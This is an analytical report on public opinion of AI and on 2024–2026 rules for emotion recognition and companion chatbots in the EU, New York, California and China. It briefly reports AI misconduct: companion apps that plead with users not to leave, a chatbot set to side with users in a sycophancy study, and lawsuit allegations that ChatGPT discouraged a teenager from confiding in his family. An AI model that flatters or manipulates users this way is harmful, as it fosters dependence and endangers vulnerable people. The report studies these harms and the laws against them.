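The 91.4 per cent is partly circular, because the same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, and someone who already disapproves of a use is more likely to tick "dishonest". To give both sides equal weight, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of those who accepted each use with the ticks of those who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 46.6 per cent, which is still a lot and means that opinion follows recognisable features of a use.

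This is consistent with a single attitude behind opposition to AI, because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues explain who objects, while Eriksson and colleagues explain which uses people object to. One person can be more hostile than her neighbour to every use of AI while both find AI companions less acceptable than AI spreadsheets.

Some of the five qualities are better reasons to object to AI than others. Developers should have to answer complaints about dishonesty and lost accountability. Calling a use "unnatural" could mean that it damages something valuable in human life or only that it is strange, and people have also called vaccines unnatural. In the equation for organisations' uses of AI, unnaturalness had a slightly larger coefficient than dishonesty. A regulator who followed only public acceptability would therefore enforce some sound objections and perhaps some prejudices.

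People with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, with a correlation of 0.22. But people who approve of AI are also more likely to try it, so companies can't infer from this correlation that opposition will fade as people try their products. Young Americans have become both more familiar with AI and more hostile to it.

### Warnings, fear and support for regulation

Several critics of AI companies worry that talk of extinction makes people forget present harms such as bias and fraud. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

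Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five headlines about either AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that the headlines each group read differed only in subject.

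Headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third experiment did not reproduce this decrease, and participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

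The title slightly overstates the results, since one experiment pointed towards distraction. Hoes was more careful in telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. The experiments also can't settle the whole dispute, because although readers can worry about both kinds of risk at once, parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space.

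It is harder to find out whether fear makes people want regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about their feelings towards AI, their support for AI policies and a petition for responsible development, but didn't report the answers in their article. Headlines would be an imperfect test anyway, because they inform people as well as frighten them. A better experiment would give two groups the same facts, one in a dry summary and the other through a victim's story. If the second group wanted stricter rules but estimated the danger no higher, that would be good evidence that feeling itself had changed their minds. If they also estimated the danger higher, they might be using the affect heuristic.

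Some people who want rules for AI have reasons other than fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. At least 13 per cent of respondents therefore supported the standards without having that concern.

### Opposition to data centres

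Organised protests against AI itself are still small. A photograph in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October 2026, before a council hearing on AI safety. Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI, has had more effect because developers usually need local permission to build them.

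In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data-centre project after residents objected to its demands for water and electricity. The developer kept pursuing the site outside the city's control, but the residents' anger led it to propose cooling the computers with air, which needs much less water. The residents had a specific complaint that engineers could partly meet, which a planner would have missed by dismissing their anger as fear of new technology.

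By October 2026, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. The Straits Times reports that noise was angering neighbours and putting pressure on politicians before November's elections. Not all of this is opposition to AI. Since 57 per cent called AI bad for society, at least roughly one adult in ten must oppose new data centres without holding that view. Some of them may use a chatbot every day and object only to the noise.

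### When reassurance is legitimate

Companies and governments want to calm people worried about AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that society may have to address moral concerns to gain the benefits of AI. Addressing these concerns could mean changing AI systems or changing how people feel about them.

Reassurance is legitimate when it gives people evidence about what they fear and would have been different if the facts were worse. A hospital that publishes its diagnostic program's error rate meets this test, because a worse program would have a higher error rate. Giving the program a friendlier voice doesn't meet it, because the hospital could do that no matter how many tumours the program missed.

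Reassurance also has to address the specific worry people have. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Proof that such trucks are safe might make him more worried about his job, because it would bring them into use sooner.

Warnings should meet the same standard. A campaigner who chooses the most frightening example because it wins signatures, however rare it is, also bypasses people's judgement. By contrast, US President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said that technology executives have signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Such a promise gives the public little to check. An independent inspection would give them more, provided that the inspector could publish failures.

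## Laws on emotion recognition and emotional dependence, 2024–2026

Since February 2025, European Union (EU) law has barred employers from using software to read emotions from workers' faces, with narrow exceptions. The ban does not cover a chatbot that infers loneliness from the messages a worker sends it at home. Most laws on AI and emotion have similar gaps because lawmakers wrote each one for a particular product, place or age group.

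### The EU's bans and the chatbots that escape them

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f)). The preamble cites the weak science behind such systems as one reason for the ban. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

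The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that work from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Its ban on using them in schools and workplaces therefore prevents a school from using a camera to score its pupils' boredom, but not from using software that looks for boredom in their essays. A call centre may not score its operators' voices for irritation, but it may score its customers' voices if it tells them. The ban's exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. According to guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, an employer can't rely on them to monitor staff for burnout.

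An ordinary chatbot falls outside this ban even if it makes a user dependent on it. The ban covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces or schools, while a chatbot infers mood from typed words and is usually used at home. Even if the user spoke to it aloud, home use would still fall outside the ban. Ifländer and colleagues point out that the Act explicitly mentions emotions only in connection with biometric systems.

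Article 5(1)(a), the ban on harmful manipulation, comes closer to addressing emotional dependence. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a choice that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Suppose an AI companion pretends to be in pain whenever its user tries to log off, and she stays up so often that she loses her job. A regulator would have a reasonable case, because the pretence deceives her about what logging off would do. The case is much weaker if the companion is only kind, always available and never critical. She may become just as dependent, but the regulator would struggle to identify the technique or the decision it distorted.

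Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed, though a lawyer might argue that an isolated pensioner is covered because of her age or circumstances.

The Act also requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI. This duty began on 2 August 2026, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The duty doesn't apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with AI, so an app that advertises an "AI girlfriend" might not have to tell its users anything more.

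### New York and California

American states have regulated companion chatbots more directly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's law was the first of the two best-known examples. The New York law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026.

New York's law covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot has to do all three, so one that never asks about emotions unprompted might not be covered. California's definition is wider. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs".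 The law exempts bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service, video-game characters that stick to the game, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT does much more than customer service, so the business exemption may not apply to it, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that SB 243 may reach chatbots not designed purely for companionship.

New York requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though it is not required more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. Someone who chats with a companion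 for 90 minutes every night would spend almost 550 hours a year doing so without receiving a three-hour reminder.

Both states require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. California also requires operators to publish the procedure. Its operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors, or telling those users to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A company that never learns its users' ages has fewer of these duties, which discourages companies from finding out. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a later bill would extend the protection for minors to exchanges of explicit material.

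In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Neither law prohibits a company from making its users emotionally dependent.

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from conducting psychotherapy but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative work. IAPP reports that several state legislatures have passed laws on disclosure and user safety.

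### China's measures on human-like services

China's Interim Measures explicitly address dependence. The authorities published a draft on 27 December 2025, adopted the final version on 10 April 2026 and put it into force on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

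They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, study programs and customer service are exempt if they offer no such interaction. Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Read literally, the article prohibits only pandering that causes both dependence and damage, so a companion that Cheng Yu depended on might be lawful if her friendships had survived.

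Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn users about over-dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. It also forbids services that have the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing addiction. A company can easily deny having such a goal, and a chatbot trained on its users' approval can foster dependence even if nobody intended it.

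Other articles are more concrete:

- Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them again when they show signs of over-dependence, and point out how long they have been chatting after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18).
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold her there (Article 19).
- If a user appears to be in immediate danger of suicide or serious financial loss, the provider must offer help and contact her guardian or emergency contact (Article 13).
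- Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services (Article 14).

Article 19 would prohibit the pleading farewell messages that De Freitas found in five companion apps. Users also have a right to copy their chat records, and providers must normally announce a shutdown in advance.

The measures encourage the use of AI companions in caring for children and keeping old people company. The draft banned simulating relatives for elderly users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final version drops this ban.

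China's rules do not forbid adults to have AI lovers, but in July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the human-like characters their users had created. The fines are too small to explain this, reaching only 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered. But regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules. A provider needs a safety assessment when it launches a human-like service, or once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also identify minors and watch for crises. Singer and Sheehan (2026) had warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft rules could impose significant burdens on companies. For a company that mainly sells an assistant, removing the characters may have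 been cheaper than supervising them.

Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, blame unclear drafting for some of the measures' weaknesses. They want sharper definitions, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a test of vulnerability that considers a user's mental condition. An age test protects a contented 17-year-old from an AI partner but does not protect a severely depressed adult.

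By December 2026 all four sets of rules were in force, at least in part.

| Rules | In force since | Notice that it is AI | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | February 2025 (bans); August 2026 (notice) | At first contact, unless obvious | Not named |
| New York | November 2025 | At the start, then every three hours | Not named |
| California | January 2026 | If users could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Not named |
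| China | July 2026 | Always, with more for dependent users | Inducing it prohibited if it damages relationships |

### A fine, an inquiry and the lawsuits

Regulators can also use older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million because it had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective way to check their age. Boles reports that the app is still banned in Italy. The authority's findings concerned privacy, and it did not rule that affection for Replika was harmful. Luka could in principle have complied without making its chatbot less affectionate.

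In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they profit from keeping users engaged. Such orders do not accuse companies of breaking the law.

Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have shaped the American debate, and *我们还是理性人吗* (Xin 辛, Shen 沈 and colleagues, 2026) names both in explaining the demand for regulation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship and that the company had failed to protect him. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. The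 companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to his death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and continued conversations about suicide that it should have ended. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of ChatGPT's replies could be true, so the number of referrals doesn't settle whether its other replies were safe.

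The crisis procedures in New York and California rest only on the claim that a chatbot's maker may respond badly to a user in danger, which can be true even if nobody can prove that the chatbot caused a suicide. Lawmakers therefore didn't need to wait for the courts to settle the cause of any death.

### Telling users that a chatbot is not human

All four sets of rules rely partly on telling people that they are talking to a machine. This can correct a mistake only if users think they are talking to a person. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion with 1,500 participants. Among those who saw no label, 98 per cent knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99 per cent of those who saw one. Nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The researchers also found that disclosing the chatbot's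 intent to persuade did make it less persuasive, so a notice may work better when it tells people something they do not already know.

Kleinert and colleagues studied a case in which the label gave people new information. They told some students that their partner in a 15-minute exchange of personal questions was human and others that it was AI, regardless of which it was. On a nine-point scale of closeness, students who believed their partner was human averaged 4.17 afterwards, and those who believed it was AI averaged 3.72, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange among students who thought they were talking to AI.

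This is a good reason to forbid chatbots from posing as people. It is weaker evidence for reminding users who already know they are talking to a chatbot, because the comparison was with students who believed their partner was human. The researchers also excluded people with mental health problems, some of whom lawmakers most want to protect, and measured closeness to a new partner rather than attachment formed over time.

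Stronger warnings have been disappointing so far. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot was instructed to take their side. Some saw no banner, and the rest saw one of three. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

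The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their inclination to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these warnings felt just as understood and cared for, and were no more willing to repair the quarrel. The warnings also didn't clearly change how right people thought they were, though the margins of error allow for a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

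The study did not measure attachment, and one conversation is too short for it to develop. Still, no banner changed how cared for users felt, and that feeling is probably closer to attachment than a rating of objectivity is. A user can accept that a chatbot flatters her and still enjoy its company, much as people enjoy compliments from a shop assistant.

Some researchers fear that reminders will backfire. In University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Celeste Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge or tease them, and that confiding strengthens attachment. Reminders might therefore deepen the attachment they are meant to prevent. She and her colleagues add that reminders could sadden people who rely on a companion chatbot and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.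 MSUToday (2026) reports their advice to consider the wording and timing of reminders carefully.

Their co-author Linnea Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not currently support the idea that reminding users a chatbot is not human reduces attachment. That is correct, but the evidence that reminders increase attachment is not much stronger. If nearly everyone already knows that the chatbot is a machine, another reminder gives them little new reason to withdraw or confide. Its effect might depend more on when it appears. A reminder may be harmless when a user opens the app, but could be cruel just after she has described her mother's death.

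A company could test this by randomly assigning consenting users different reminders, then comparing their attachment, distress and contact with friends after several months. Until someone runs such a test, legislators will have very little evidence that disclosure prevents dependence, although they already have good evidence that it prevents some deception.

### What each kind of rule costs

Disclosure is popular partly because it intrudes little. Xin (辛, 2026) writes in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that the American approach leaves users to make their own choices and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats them as vulnerable members of a society. This contrast fits the rules on adults' emotional dependence fairly well. The two countries' rules on crises are more alike, since both require companies to act when a user seems suicidal, although only China requires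 them to call the user's family.

Design bans go further by restricting what a chatbot may do. Some, such as a ban on pleading with users who say goodbye, are easy to check. A ban on excessive pandering is much harder to apply, because companies and regulators may disagree about when sympathy becomes excessive.

Such bans also restrict speech. An American company could argue that a law against affectionate replies is censorship, and the early ruling in the Garcia case did not finally settle that question. The danger is plainer in China, where the article that prohibits inducing dependence also prohibits content that conflicts with "socialist core values", so a provider that monitors intimate conversations for one must also monitor them for the other. Free-speech objections are weaker against a narrow rule on how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye, because the user has already asked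 to leave.

Age limits respect adults' choices while protecting young people who are still learning how relationships work. China bars minors from having virtual partners, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. The objection is that some teenagers have nobody else to talk to. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it could end up banning minors from using conversational AI altogether. Limiting only romantic role play avoids most of this problem, since a chatbot can still help a teenager find a counsellor.

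To enforce an age limit, providers must also find out who is a minor, and adults may have to prove their age to discuss their private lives. Dong and Wang's proposal to consider users' mental condition would protect some people whom age limits do not cover, but it would require providers to collect or infer even more sensitive information.

Requiring companies to measure harm could eventually show which of the other rules work. From July 2027, chatbot operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number is hard to interpret because it could rise when more users are in danger or when the company gets better at noticing them. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required regular independent audits and a count of how often chatbots themselves brought up suicide. The final law omits these requirements,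 which would have given the public more information about the product.

China's safety assessments must cover users' ages, how long they use a service and how the provider handles crises. The assessments do not have to compare users with people who don't have an AI companion, so they can show heavy use but not whether it caused harm.

Measuring users' emotions invades their privacy most when a company acts on the results. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 100 of whom are in serious danger in a given month. Its software correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or 999 people. If the company rings a relative of every flagged user, as China's rules require when a life is clearly in danger, 11 out of 12 calls will be mistaken. Some will reveal a relationship or an illness that the user had mentioned only to the chatbot, and people who hear of such calls may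 stop mentioning suicide to it. The company could reduce both harms by having a trained person read the flagged messages and contact the user first, though a stranger would then be reading a conversation the user thought was private.
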